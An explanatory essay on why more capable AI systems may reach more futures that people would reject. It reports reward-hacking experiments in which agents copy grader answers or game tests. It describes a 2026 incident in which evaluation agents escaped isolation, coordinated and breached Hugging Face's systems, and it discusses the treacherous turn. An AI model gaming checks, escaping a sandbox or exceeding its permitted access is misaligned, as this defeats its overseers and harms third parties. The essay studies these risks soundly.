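# How growing capability enlarges the set of reachable futures and can shrink the share that is acceptable

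## The argument and the terms it uses

One worry about advanced artificial intelligence is that a more capable system can reach more futures, and that people would reject most of the added ones. According to this argument, a system that chooses among them by an imperfect goal will probably choose a bad one, even if the same goal gave good results while the system was weak. The argument owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and its standard example is an instruction to make people smile.

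Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, came close to proposing such an instruction in 2001. His plan, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories* (2008), was to build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then to hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their goal. A crude version would simply produce as many smiles as it could. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), follows a system like this as its options grow and its instruction stays the same. At first it can get a smile only by doing its job well enough to please someone. Once it controls a few robots, it can tickle people or stretch their mouths with steel fingers. Once it knows enough about people, it can give them heroin.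 With control over matter at the molecular scale, it could fill every galaxy within reach with tiny smiling shapes, because many more of them than human faces fit in the same space.

### The terms

A cook making dinner from a cupboard is a humble case, but it has all the parts.

An *outcome* is a way the world could turn out, described in enough detail for someone to judge it, such as a particular stew on the table at seven with the kitchen in a particular state. An agent's *reachable set* contains every outcome it could bring about with the actions, knowledge and resources it has. A cook's reachable set contains every dinner that the cupboard, the available hour and the cook's skill allow. *Capability* is what an agent is able to bring about. It grows when the reachable set gets larger (a fuller cupboard), when the agent searches the set better (a cook who thinks of more dishes), or both.

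The *acceptable region* is the set of outcomes that meet some standard, which anyone using the term has to specify. Nearly every dinner meets the standard that nobody falls ill, but very few meet the standard that the guests ask for the recipe. For the future of humanity, the usual standards are survival, a decent future and a near-best future, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

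The *acceptable share* is the size of the acceptable region within the reachable set divided by the size of the whole reachable set. If the cook could make twenty dinners and fifteen of them are safe to eat, the share is three quarters. That figure comes from counting dinners, which is only one *measure*, or rule for assigning sizes to sets of outcomes. Another measure weights each dinner by the chance that someone picking ingredients blindfolded would make it. That person would mostly make the five unsafe dinners, so the share might drop to a tenth even though the possible dinners haven't changed. A claim that acceptable futures are "a tiny share" of the possible ones therefore has no definite meaning until someone names the measure.

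*True values* are the standard by which people would judge outcomes, if there is a single such standard; formal models write it as a function. A *proxy* is the objective an agent pursues, which only approximates the true values. A restaurant that pays its cook for every plate that comes back empty is using empty plates as a proxy for satisfied diners, and the cook can score well by serving very small portions. *Optimization power* is how strongly a process concentrates on the outcomes that score highest by its own objective. A cook who tries two hundred recipes and serves the top scorer has much more optimization power than one who serves the first tolerable idea, and is also much more likely to discover that small portions score well.

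### The four premises

With these terms the argument takes four steps.

1. Greater capability adds reachable outcomes.
2. The acceptable region grows proportionally more slowly than the reachable set, so the acceptable share falls.
3. The process that selects the outcome does not track acceptability closely enough to make up for the falling share.
4. People believe the acceptable region is large because they survey only the futures they can imagine.

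The conclusion is that a sufficiently capable agent will probably bring about an unacceptable outcome, and that the apparently large number of good futures is no reason to expect otherwise.

Premise 1 is about what physics and technology permit. Premise 2 is about values, since it depends on what share of possible futures people would approve of. Premise 3 is about the agent. Premise 4 is about the people doing the forecasting. It explains away a reason for doubting premise 2, but the first half of the conclusion follows from the other three premises alone.

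Premise 2 concerns the share of reachable futures that are acceptable, which can fall even as the number of acceptable futures grows. Suppose a weak agent can reach 10 outcomes, 8 of them acceptable, and a stronger one can reach 1,000, 80 of them acceptable. The stronger agent has ten times as many acceptable outcomes open to it, but the share has fallen from 80 percent to 8 percent. Yudkowsky expects good futures to be large and strange. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he welcomes a galactic civilization of beings whose pleasures he could not begin to share, and says this is what the future looks like if things go right.

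The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The 8 percent in the example is a probability only if the agent chooses blindly, and competent agents don't. With two hundred jars of spice, almost every random mixture is inedible, yet well-stocked kitchens turn out better food than bare ones because the cook chooses with the diners in mind. If one outcome in a thousand is acceptable, the selection process must favour each acceptable outcome over each unacceptable one by 999 to 1 to reach even odds, which a cook can easily do but luck is unlikely to. Selection by a proxy can also make things worse. In *Edge instantiation*, another of the Arbital entries, Yudkowsky argues that the problem with the smiles is more than an unlucky draw from the many things that count as smiles, because the highest-scoring outcomes tend to lie at extremes.

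In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky's scenario was incoherent because it imagined an AI clever enough to take control of the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a tiny smiley-face from a human one. Such an AI could tell them apart, but that ability doesn't determine which of them its objective rewards. *Magical Categories* also has an answer that grants nearly all of Hibbard's complaint. Suppose the machine acquires a concept that covers exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While it is weak, it has to please its programmers to get smiles. Once it is strong enough, it can wire real human faces into permanent smiles. Unlike the tiny smiley-faces, this outcome doesn't depend on a badly drawn category. It happens because the category, though perfectly drawn, was never what anyone wanted.

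Hibbard had made a better objection three years earlier, in an email to SL4, a mailing list on superhuman intelligence. Replying to Yudkowsky in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world, and that this model will equate human happiness with a loving family, enough food, freedom and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with things like drug addiction. A baby's simple responses to warmth and milk grow into a rich attachment to its mother. If every capable learner developed this way, premise 3 would be false, because better guidance would arrive along with the extra options. But Hibbard's evidence is human development, which may not hold for every learner, since human brains may be built to elaborate simple rewards in that direction. An accurate model of what causes smiles would include both a loving family and heroin,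 and which of them the system pursues depends on how its objective scores each one.

The support for premise 4 is mostly anecdote and armchair psychology. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* gives the example of someone trying to open a stuck jar, who never considers dynamite because people look for plans they would like and don't spend effort on the rest. The entry then notes a problem with this explanation, which implies that chess players can't find their opponents' best moves, when they clearly can. Perhaps, it suggests, people need a deliberate effort to reason from another agent's goals, and don't make that effort for a machine they feel warmly about. Or they may find some goals hard to reason from at all, since nobody in our evolutionary past wanted a universe of tiny smiling shapes. A more mundane possibility is that people notice that happy humans smile more and stop there,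 without asking what would produce the most smiles.

The entry cites no experiments, but some cases illustrate the argument. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) recalls biologists who expected that selecting groups for small populations would produce animals that restrained their breeding. When researchers enforced that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. Arbital's *unforeseen maximum* describes a case closer to AI. In 2009 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a machine should maximize how much better it gets at compressing its sensory data, which he expected to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the machine would score higher by building devices that encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the key.

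These examples, which a critic selected, show that clever people sometimes overlook the winning option, but they give no estimate of how much people fail to imagine or how bad it is. Poor imagination alone would hide wonderful futures as readily as dreadful ones. Premise 4 relies on the more specific claim about the dynamite to explain why the overlooked options skew bad. If people screen out the plans they would hate before those plans come to mind, then the plans they overlook are worse, on average, than the ones they see.

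### Where the argument came from

Yudkowsky's 2003 exchange with Hibbard already contains most of the argument. In the message Hibbard was answering, Yudkowsky wrote that a goal of happy faces and voices could be met by "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and that the goal would appear to work as long as the AI lacked the physical ability to replace people with them. He published the example in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008). Hibbard's 2006 reply criticizes that chapter.

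Premise 2 is based on *Value is Fragile*. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing forever. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time. He concludes that a future shaped by goals that aren't inherited in detail from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". The standard here is worth rather than the avoidance of extinction, so a future full of living minds could still fail it.

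The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this failure perverse instantiation in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains the term as an AI doing what you ask when the easiest way to satisfy the request turns out to be unforeseen and destructive. Bostrom also used the smiles example. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) recounts his version, in which the AI paralyses everyone's facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles.

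Yudkowsky's Arbital entries of the mid-2010s then separated the idea into parts. *Unforeseen maximum* compares the options a programmer has in mind with the options the AI will consider. *Context disaster* compares the AI's options during development with its options after a gain in capability. The first comparison belongs with premise 4 and the second with premise 1. *Unforeseen maximum* also comes closest to stating premise 2 outright, in its summary of the fragility claim, which is that among all the outcomes a superintelligence could achieve, true goodness has a narrow peak and falls off quickly on every side.

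The current statement of the argument for general readers is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares (2025). Its subtitle, *why superhuman AI would kill us all*, makes human survival the standard for an acceptable future. That standard is much easier to meet than the one in *Value is Fragile*, so predicting that the future will fail it is a stronger claim, and evidence that human values are intricate does not automatically support that claim.

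### Why the argument does not require hostility

None of the four premises involves malice, and Yudkowsky designed one of his early examples to exclude it. The Outcome Pump in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is an imaginary device with no mind. It contains a small time machine that resets time with a probability its user can set for each outcome, which makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely. In the example, the user's mother is trapped in a burning building. In a hurry, he sets the device so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

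The device acts without malice, and it has nothing to misunderstand. In a note he added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to people who read the essay as a prediction that advanced AI would fail to understand human values. He wrote that his point was how much one would have to specify to make a superintelligence *want* the right thing, regardless of what it could understand or predict.

Deception is a further ingredient that the argument can do without, and *Context disaster* separates the two with a little notation. Write $V$ for people's true values, with zero standing for the value of never running the system, and $U$ for the proxy the system pursues. Let $\Pi_1$ be the policies it can devise early on and $\Pi_2$ the wider range it can devise later. "More options, more problems", as Arbital calls the case, occurs when

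$$E[V \mid \text{best policy in } \Pi_1 \text{ by } U] > 0 \quad \text{and later} \quad E[V \mid \text{best policy in } \Pi_2 \text{ by } U] < 0.$$

At the early stage, the programmers and the system both reasonably expect a good result. At the later stage, the system expects a result that people would rate below zero, but goes ahead because it maximizes $U$. In Bostrom's "treacherous turn", an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough not to. That case differs only in that the system already expects at the early stage that its policy will end below zero, while the programmers still expect it to end above zero.

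Watching a weak system's behaviour may not reveal either problem, because a system that only lacks options doesn't behave badly yet, and a deceptive one hides its bad behaviour.

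## How greater capability adds reachable outcomes

A weak system can gain options in several ways, some of which don't look like upgrades from outside. A scale that weighs to the gram lets the cook make more dishes, because finer actions include the amounts between one spoonful and two. Permission to start the day before adds sourdough, which can't be made in an hour. A cook who learns that beaten egg white sets in a low oven can make meringue from the same cupboard, so a better model of the world adds options even when nothing else changes. New technology, such as a freezer, adds ice cream, and more money adds a dinner for forty. Finally, the landlord may have left the wine cellar unlocked, which puts the wine within the cook's reach even though nobody intended that and a list of the cupboard's contents wouldn't include it.

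AI systems gain options in the same ways. A robot gets finer motor control, a coding agent gets a longer time limit, or a company buys more computers. In Arbital's smiles story, the system discovers the heroin option by reading Wikipedia, so it gains that option from knowledge alone. Designers have the most trouble with options like the unlocked cellar, because they would have blocked them if they had known about them.

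Premise 1 is close to true by definition. If an agent has the actions $A$ and someone adds more, so that it now has $A'$ with $A \subseteq A'$, then its reachable set $R$ can only stay the same or grow:

$$R(A) \subseteq R(A')$$

If everything else stays the same, a more capable agent can ignore its new options and do what it would have done before. But if its rivals are also improving, it can lose options, like a chess player who gets better but moves up to a much harder league.

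### Having an option and finding it

A bicycle lock with five dials of ten digits has 100,000 combinations. A thief who needs five seconds for each can try them all in about six days, and could enter the right one on the first try. Someone who watched the owner open the lock has the same options but can search them better, because they have some idea of which combination to try.

With ten dials of twenty symbols each, trying every combination would take about 1.6 million years, so it seems pedantic to insist that the thief "can" open the lock. Arbital avoids this by counting only the policies that an AI can understand and invent. By that definition, better search gives an AI more options. The difference between an option the agent lacks and one it hasn't thought of still matters for safety. Taking a tool away removes an option whether or not the agent would have thought of it. If the tool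 stays, trusting the agent not to think of that option works only until the agent gets better at searching.

Two experiments show language models on either side of this distinction. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), agents had a tool that could act on another agent's part of the job, which they weren't authorized to do. When the list of candidate actions left out the unauthorized one, none of the three models took it in any of 624 trials, although the tool was always available. Violations appeared only when the list included the action, and they were more common when it also stated what the action would achieve. The paper doesn't claim that a model always needs to see an unauthorized action listed before taking it.

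In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played a series of text games that contained an exploit. Three of them discovered it for themselves, often after several games of ordinary wins and losses, and then almost always used it again. The exploit had been there since the first game, so discovering it did not change which options were available.

### Plans, outcomes and physical limits

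An agent with $k$ choices at each of $n$ steps has $k^n$ possible plans. Ten choices over five steps give 100,000 plans. Doubling both the choices and the steps gives 10.24 trillion, about a hundred million times as many.

However, many plans lead to the same outcome. Suppose each choice is how many whole pounds to put into a jar, with a minimum of £1, and only the final total matters.

| Choices per step | Steps | Plans | Different totals |
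|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100,000 | 46 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.2 million | 96 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | 91 |
| 20 | 10 | 10.24 trillion | 191 |

The number of plans grows by a factor of a hundred million, while the number of outcomes grows only about fourfold. If the rent is due in week three, the amount in the jar by then also matters, so more of the plans lead to different outcomes. The number of outcomes therefore depends on what the person judging them cares about. In a world without chance, there can't be more outcomes than plans, but there can be far fewer, so a large number of plans doesn't by itself show that the range of futures is vast.

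Physics rules out some outcomes for every agent, such as sending a message faster than light or getting more energy out of an engine than its fuel contains. Scarcity rules out some combinations of outcomes, because steel that goes into a bridge can't also go into a ship. An agent also can't steer towards an outcome if it can't predict which actions lead there, and some things, such as the weather a month ahead, are hard to predict however good the forecaster is.

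Many outcomes remain reachable within these limits. There are about 4.6 million ways to divide 100 identical units of a resource among five uses, and about 70 million ways to divide 200, so doubling even a strictly limited budget multiplies the possible divisions by about fifteen. But the limits matter for particular scenarios. The scenario in which tiny smiling shapes fill the galaxies requires molecular manufacturing and travel between galaxies, neither of which anyone has demonstrated, while the heroin scenario requires only things that already exist.

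### Good behaviour over a narrow set of options

A natural response is to test the system before expanding what it can do. The philosopher John Danaher called this the "safety test objection" to catastrophe scenarios. The objection is that rigorous testing in a constrained environment, before release, should establish whether an AI is friendly. But good behaviour in the test may not carry over, a possibility Arbital calls the context change problem.

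The entry compares testing to drawing from a barrel. Random draws from one barrel support statistical guarantees about later draws from that barrel, but not about draws from a different one. This needn't lead to general scepticism, since nobody thinks that electrons weighed before 1 January 2017 came from a different barrel than electrons weighed afterwards. With AI there are specific reasons to expect a difference, including that the stronger system has more options to choose from. Patching makes the difference worse. When the programmers in the smiles story stop the system from tickling people, they block one easy way to produce smiles but leave the system's tendency to use such methods in place, and the problem returns when it finds one they haven't blocked.

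Good behaviour in tests can be weak evidence about a system's goal. Suppose a system is equally likely to aim at making people happy or at making them smile. If both goals lead to the same action in every test, a thousand days of good behaviour leave the odds unchanged. If instead each test has a 1 percent chance of including an option, such as tickling, that only a system aiming at smiles would take, that system would pass a hundred tests with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. Passing all hundred therefore lowers the chance that the system aims at smiles from 50 percent to about 27 percent. After a thousand passed tests the chance is negligible, provided the system isn't hiding its preferences.

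Danaher's objection is right about tests that contain the revealing options. But testers can't deliberately include options they haven't thought of, and a realistic test of dangerous options is itself somewhat dangerous.

A system can also pass a safety test because it hasn't understood it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of small puzzle worlds from 2017 into text games for language models. One puzzle tests whether an agent will accept an interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about the highest possible score on the hidden safety measure. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the interruption tile for something to collect and walked straight onto it. A model that recognised the tile could also walk round it, and the high score is no evidence that it wouldn't.

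### Early experiments with small networks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when capability grows and a flawed objective stays fixed. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, on four simulated tasks: driving automated cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, dosing insulin for a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine proxy rewards across these tasks, trained each agent on a proxy, and scored it by a different reward that they had designated the true one.

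They mostly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. As checks, they also varied the number of training steps, the fineness of the actions and the quality of the observations. Five of the nine proxies led to a policy with low true reward. In four of those five, true reward fell suddenly at a particular network size, and the agent's behavior visibly changed.

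The check on fineness is the cleanest test of the effect of a larger set of actions. In the traffic task, the agent chose an acceleration, which the researchers rounded to the nearest multiple of some step size. Shrinking the step gave the agent more accelerations to choose from while the network stayed the same size. The proxy reward remained roughly constant, but the true reward fell, meaning the outcomes were worse for the people in the cars. Premise 1 combined with a poor proxy would predict this, though it is one result in one simulator.

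One traffic task rewarded high average speed, although the real aim was short journeys. Small networks learned to merge their car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large networks learned to keep the car stopped on the ramp, so highway traffic stayed fast but the car's passengers were stuck. The small networks could also stop their cars, so the larger networks had become better at searching but had not gained a new action. Pan and colleagues cover both better search and new actions with the term "optimization power", which they define as the effective search space of policies that an agent can access.

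In the other two checks, the agent again did no better on the true reward. More testing for infections gave the epidemic agent better information, but its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward was slightly lower. Longer training in *Riverraid* raised both rewards at first, but the true reward later declined. The same pattern has been seen in language models trained against learned reward models.

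How much these results support the worry depends on the researchers' choice of true reward, which is easier to dispute in the insulin and epidemic tasks than in the three traffic tasks. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost to a patient without much money. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin, but at \$0.32 a unit the extra insulin cost more than the \$1,350 hospital visits it prevented. Many patients would still consider that an improvement. In the epidemic task, the agent classed as misaligned kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting before the public could see any need for it, and the objection was political.

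### What agents built on language models add

Research has since moved to language models that write code and use tools, and to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the measure of success. Several of these studies vary the length of the task or the agent's access to files, so they test particular ways the set of reachable outcomes grows.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to write thirty programs. The researchers' own versions ranged from about 1,500 lines to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked the features in combination, which the specification also required. The study measured hacking by the gap between the two pass rates. One agent, for example, submitted as its compiler a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible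 tests. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The researchers suggest that the number of ways for parts of a program to interact grows much faster than the number of tests of single parts, so a longer program leaves more ways to pass the visible tests without working.

Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation, and an honest agent that failed to make the parts of its program fit together would produce the same gap as one that cheated. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured cheating more directly by logging what thirteen models did on chains of linked tasks. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, somewhat more common in chains of three or four, and much more common at five, after which the rate levelled off. But Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task also being the first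 whose result the agent cannot check for itself, so neither experiment isolates the effect of length.

The evidence about access is better, because researchers can remove a file and rerun the same agent. One of Thaman's tasks was to find certain entries in a large log, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. OpenAI's model o3 listed the folder's contents, found the grader's index, and copied the answers in two steps. When the index was out of reach, the same model did the task as intended. This and several similar changes reduced exploits across all the models from 6.5 percent of runs to 0.8 percent, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

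Removing access to prevent bad outcomes sometimes removes good ones too. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used programming tasks that nobody can pass without cheating. Hiding the test files brought cheating close to zero but also made the agents worse at the ordinary versions of the tasks, because honest programmers use tests too. Letting the agents read the files but not change them restored their performance on the ordinary versions but left some ways to cheat.

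Thaman also made the tasks harder while leaving the available exploits unchanged. The median successful honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. No model cheated less often as a result, and o3's cheating rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. Since the agent had the same exploits as before, the change was in how it selects: cheating had become more attractive compared with solving the task honestly.

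### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's own evaluations turned out to have an opening its designers had not intended. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the evaluation measured how well the company's models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents ran on isolated virtual computers. The designers intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, and to reach only an internal service that supplied software packages.

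Agents combined previously unknown flaws to communicate with one another, get onto the internet, and break into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolation beforehand, but the designers' list of what the agents could do was wrong, and the agents found the mistakes before the company did.

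Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and how about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to inform the others. A group's reachable set can therefore contain outcomes that are in no single member's set, and a careful list of what one agent could do would have missed these milestones. The investigators warn that they relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and that their data lacked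 a small part of the activity.

Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had unintentionally been given a task with no honest solution. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Such an agent could succeed only in ways its designers did not have in mind.

An internal team at OpenAI had already seen some of these newly reachable outcomes in late May, when it noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what those signs meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. An organisation can therefore underestimate the set of reachable outcomes even when its own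 records contain the evidence.

Agents with this much reach don't always use it. In this incident, some read the message board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. OpenAI later ran the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than a hundred in some conditions, even though its skills were the same.

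The attack also gained the agents nothing. Many already had the answer to their task but believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained it, so they kept trying to defeat a check that OpenAI hadn't implemented. If they had understood the scorer better, they could have cheated with less effort and stopped.

### Capability that closes off outcomes

That last detail suggests an objection to premise 1, because capability also removes outcomes. Competent agents have fewer accidents because they notice the pan catching fire and can keep things steady that a weaker agent would let drift. If the dangerous futures are mostly accidents, a more capable agent might face fewer of them.

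Suppose a valley has a one in twenty chance of flooding each year. The villagers can't control the floods, so their chance of a century without one is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent. Then they build a dam that can hold back any flood, or release one whenever the keeper opens the gates. If we describe a century only by which years flood, the keeper can now bring about any of $2^{100}$ centuries, or roughly $10^{30}$. Only one of these has no floods, but a keeper who wants that one will get it almost every time.

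The objection and the premise are both right, because they concern different sets of futures. The dam greatly enlarges the set of futures that someone could choose, which is the set Premise 1 is about. It also nearly eliminates the futures that would have happened to the valley whatever anyone chose, and that may matter a great deal to people whose main danger is bad luck.

Whether the villagers benefit depends on the keeper's goals. A keeper who earns money from every unit of electricity has a reason to keep the reservoir full, which leaves no room to catch the spring melt. With this much control, an agent that can hold the world in one condition can also keep it there after people change their minds.

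Greater capability helped in some experiments. Pan and colleagues tested one *Riverraid* proxy that rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the true score rose along with the proxy. A few agents, however, found a bug that let them sit still at the start of the level. In a boat-racing puzzle used by Çağatan and Zhao, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single rewarding square, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps as the designers intended. When they trained smaller models on such puzzles, the gap between the visible reward and the hidden one widened. They attribute this to too little exploration, because the models settled into a routine that earned reward before they had discovered the safer one.

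Stronger models also had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found that among Anthropic's reasoning models the more capable ones cheated less. The agents in the July incident came from newer and highly capable models, so the trend isn't uniform. Where it holds, the stronger models could still have cheated in every way the weaker ones could, but they cheated less often because they could do the job.

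## When the acceptable share falls, and by which measure

A larger set of reachable futures isn't necessarily worse, since a cook who learns ten new dishes may learn ten good ones. Premise 2 claims that people would reject most of what capability makes possible, so the acceptable share falls. The simplest argument for this premise is a multiplication.

### Multiplying features

An outcome has many features, such as the oxygen content of the air, the price of bread, and whether people have anything worth doing. Suppose an outcome is acceptable only if every feature falls within some range, and that each feature of a randomly chosen outcome has a 90 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others. With $n$ features, the acceptable share is $0.9^n$.

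| Features | Acceptable share |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | about $10^{-46}$ |

Capability matters here because a weak agent can't change most features. A cook can't make the air unbreathable, so the air is fine whichever dinner the cook makes. An agent that ran heavy industry across the whole planet could change the air, which would then be one more thing that could go wrong. People are adapted to most of the features that nobody can yet control, so those features are acceptable by default until someone gains control of them.

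The number of acceptable outcomes can grow enormously while their share of all outcomes falls close to zero. If each feature has ten settings and nine of them are acceptable, every new feature multiplies the number of acceptable outcomes by nine and the number of all outcomes by ten, so the acceptable share falls by a tenth. Going from 10 features to 100 raises the number of acceptable outcomes from about 3.5 billion to about $10^{95}$.

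The table also depends heavily on the figure of 90 percent per feature. At 99 percent, 100 features leave a share of 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent, 1,000 features leave about the same share. The share may also level off if each new feature is less likely to fail than the last. If the first feature fails 10 percent of the time, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on, the share never drops below 81 percent. Premise 2 therefore requires later features to keep adding a meaningful risk of failure.

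### When the share does not fall

Many features don't matter to anyone. An agent that could rearrange every grain of dust on the far side of the Moon would have vastly more outcomes to choose from, but people would accept all the arrangements equally. Such a feature has a pass rate of 100 percent, so it doesn't change the acceptable share. Most physical detail is probably like this, so the length of a complete description of the world is a poor guide to how many features to include in the multiplication.

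Features can also pass or fail together. When the power fails, the peas and the fish both thaw, so "the peas are frozen" and "the fish is frozen" are nearly one feature. Suppose 100 features each fail 10 percent of the time. If they are independent, the acceptable share is 0.003 percent, but if they come in ten independent blocks whose features all pass or fail together, it is 35 percent. Dependence can also lower the share. If ten features each fail 10 percent of the time and no two fail at once, one of them is always failing and the share is zero. Competition for a fixed budget tends to lower the share in this way, because whatever is spent on one feature is unavailable to the others.

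Finally, the share can hold steady if enough of the outcomes that capability adds are acceptable. If a weak agent can reach 100 outcomes, 80 of them acceptable, and a stronger one can reach 900 more, 720 of them acceptable, the share is still 80 percent. Some new options repair harm. When a town gets a clinic, its reachable outcomes include someone recovering from an infection that would previously have killed them.

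The multiplication assumes that a failure on any one feature can't be repaired or offset. If an outcome were acceptable whenever at least 80 percent of its features passed, the acceptable share would rise from 93 percent with 10 features to 99.9 percent with 100. The argument therefore depends on single failures being enough to ruin an outcome, as Yudkowsky thinks they would for a mind that has every human value except boredom. This is clearly true of breathable air but not of the price of bread. The number of features for which it is true depends partly on the standard, since there are fewer ways to fail at survival than at reaching a near-best future.

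Multiplying pass rates shows how the acceptable share could become tiny. We can't tell whether it actually does, because nobody has a list of the features that matter with a pass rate for each.

### A theorem about perfect states

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a result in which the share of good states determines how much error people can afford. Their simplest model has a finite set $X$ of world states. People give each state a value $f(x)$ between 0, the worst imaginable, and 1, the best. The agent has its own value function $g$ on the same scale. Researchers can't make $g$ identical to $f$, but they can guarantee that the two disagree on at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states:

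$$\Pr_{x \sim \text{uniform}(X)}[g(x) \neq f(x)] \le \beta$$

Any $g$ that meets this condition counts as a proxy, and the researchers let the agent loose on the world.

Their definition of an optimizer covers many kinds of agent. It starts from some probability distribution $p$ over the states. As its power $k$ grows, the expected value of $g$ never falls, and in the limit all the probability ends up on states where $g$ is at or near its maximum. Cross and colleagues then call $g$ *η-catastrophic* for $f$ if, for every starting distribution $p$ and every such optimizer $\Omega$,

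$$\limsup_{k \to \infty} E_{\Omega_k(g,p)}[f(x)] \le \eta$$

Enough power brings the value people can expect down to η or lower, whatever route the agent takes. If η is the value of the worst state of the world, $g$ is simply called *catastrophic*.

Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which makes four states. People value it at 0.9 when both trains go straight, at 0.7 or 0.4 when only one makes a needless turn, and at 0 when both turn and crash. A proxy that copies the first three values but gives the crash a 1 differs from people's values in only one of the four states, but an agent that maximizes this proxy will crash the trains.

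People don't rate any state at the junction as perfect. In every world where that is true, and where people don't value all the states equally, a proxy can be catastrophic even if it misgrades only one state. Twenty switches have about a million settings, so researchers could rule out such proxies only by requiring an error rate below about one in a million, which means allowing no errors at all.

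Perfect states change this. Nothing can score above 1, so a proxy can't rank the worst state above a perfect one that it has graded correctly. It has to mark down every perfect state and then promote the worst one. If people use at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when

$$\beta \ge \frac{\text{number of perfect states} + 1}{\text{number of all states}}$$

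A proxy with fewer errors can't be catastrophic. A catastrophic proxy must fail with every optimizer, so it must mark down every perfect state. If it left even one at 1, some optimizer could choose that state. If it marked down the perfect states and made no other errors, the worst states could rank highest only if there were no states in between, which is why the proof requires that people use at least three values.

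| All states | Perfect states | Error at which a catastrophic proxy can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 99,999 | 10% |

Increasing the number of states from a thousand to a million, with the same 99 perfect ones, makes the test a thousand times stricter. Raising the number of perfect states in proportion restores the original threshold. In this model, people's protection depends on the share of perfect states rather than their absolute number, much as premise 2 would suggest.

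The protection doesn't extend to states that are merely very good. Imagine a million states, one worth 0 and all the others worth 0.99. A proxy that makes a single error, scoring the worst state as 1, can send the agent there instead of to a state worth 0.99. The theorem therefore has little bearing on standards such as survival or a decent future, since it depends on people giving some states the highest possible score.

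Staying below the threshold isn't safe either, because the definition of "catastrophic" is demanding. With 99 perfect states, a proxy could score all of them correctly and make only one error, giving the worst state a 1 as well. An agent that chose at random among the 100 tied states would pick the worst state 1% of the time. The definition doesn't count this proxy as catastrophic, since some optimizers would choose a perfect state.

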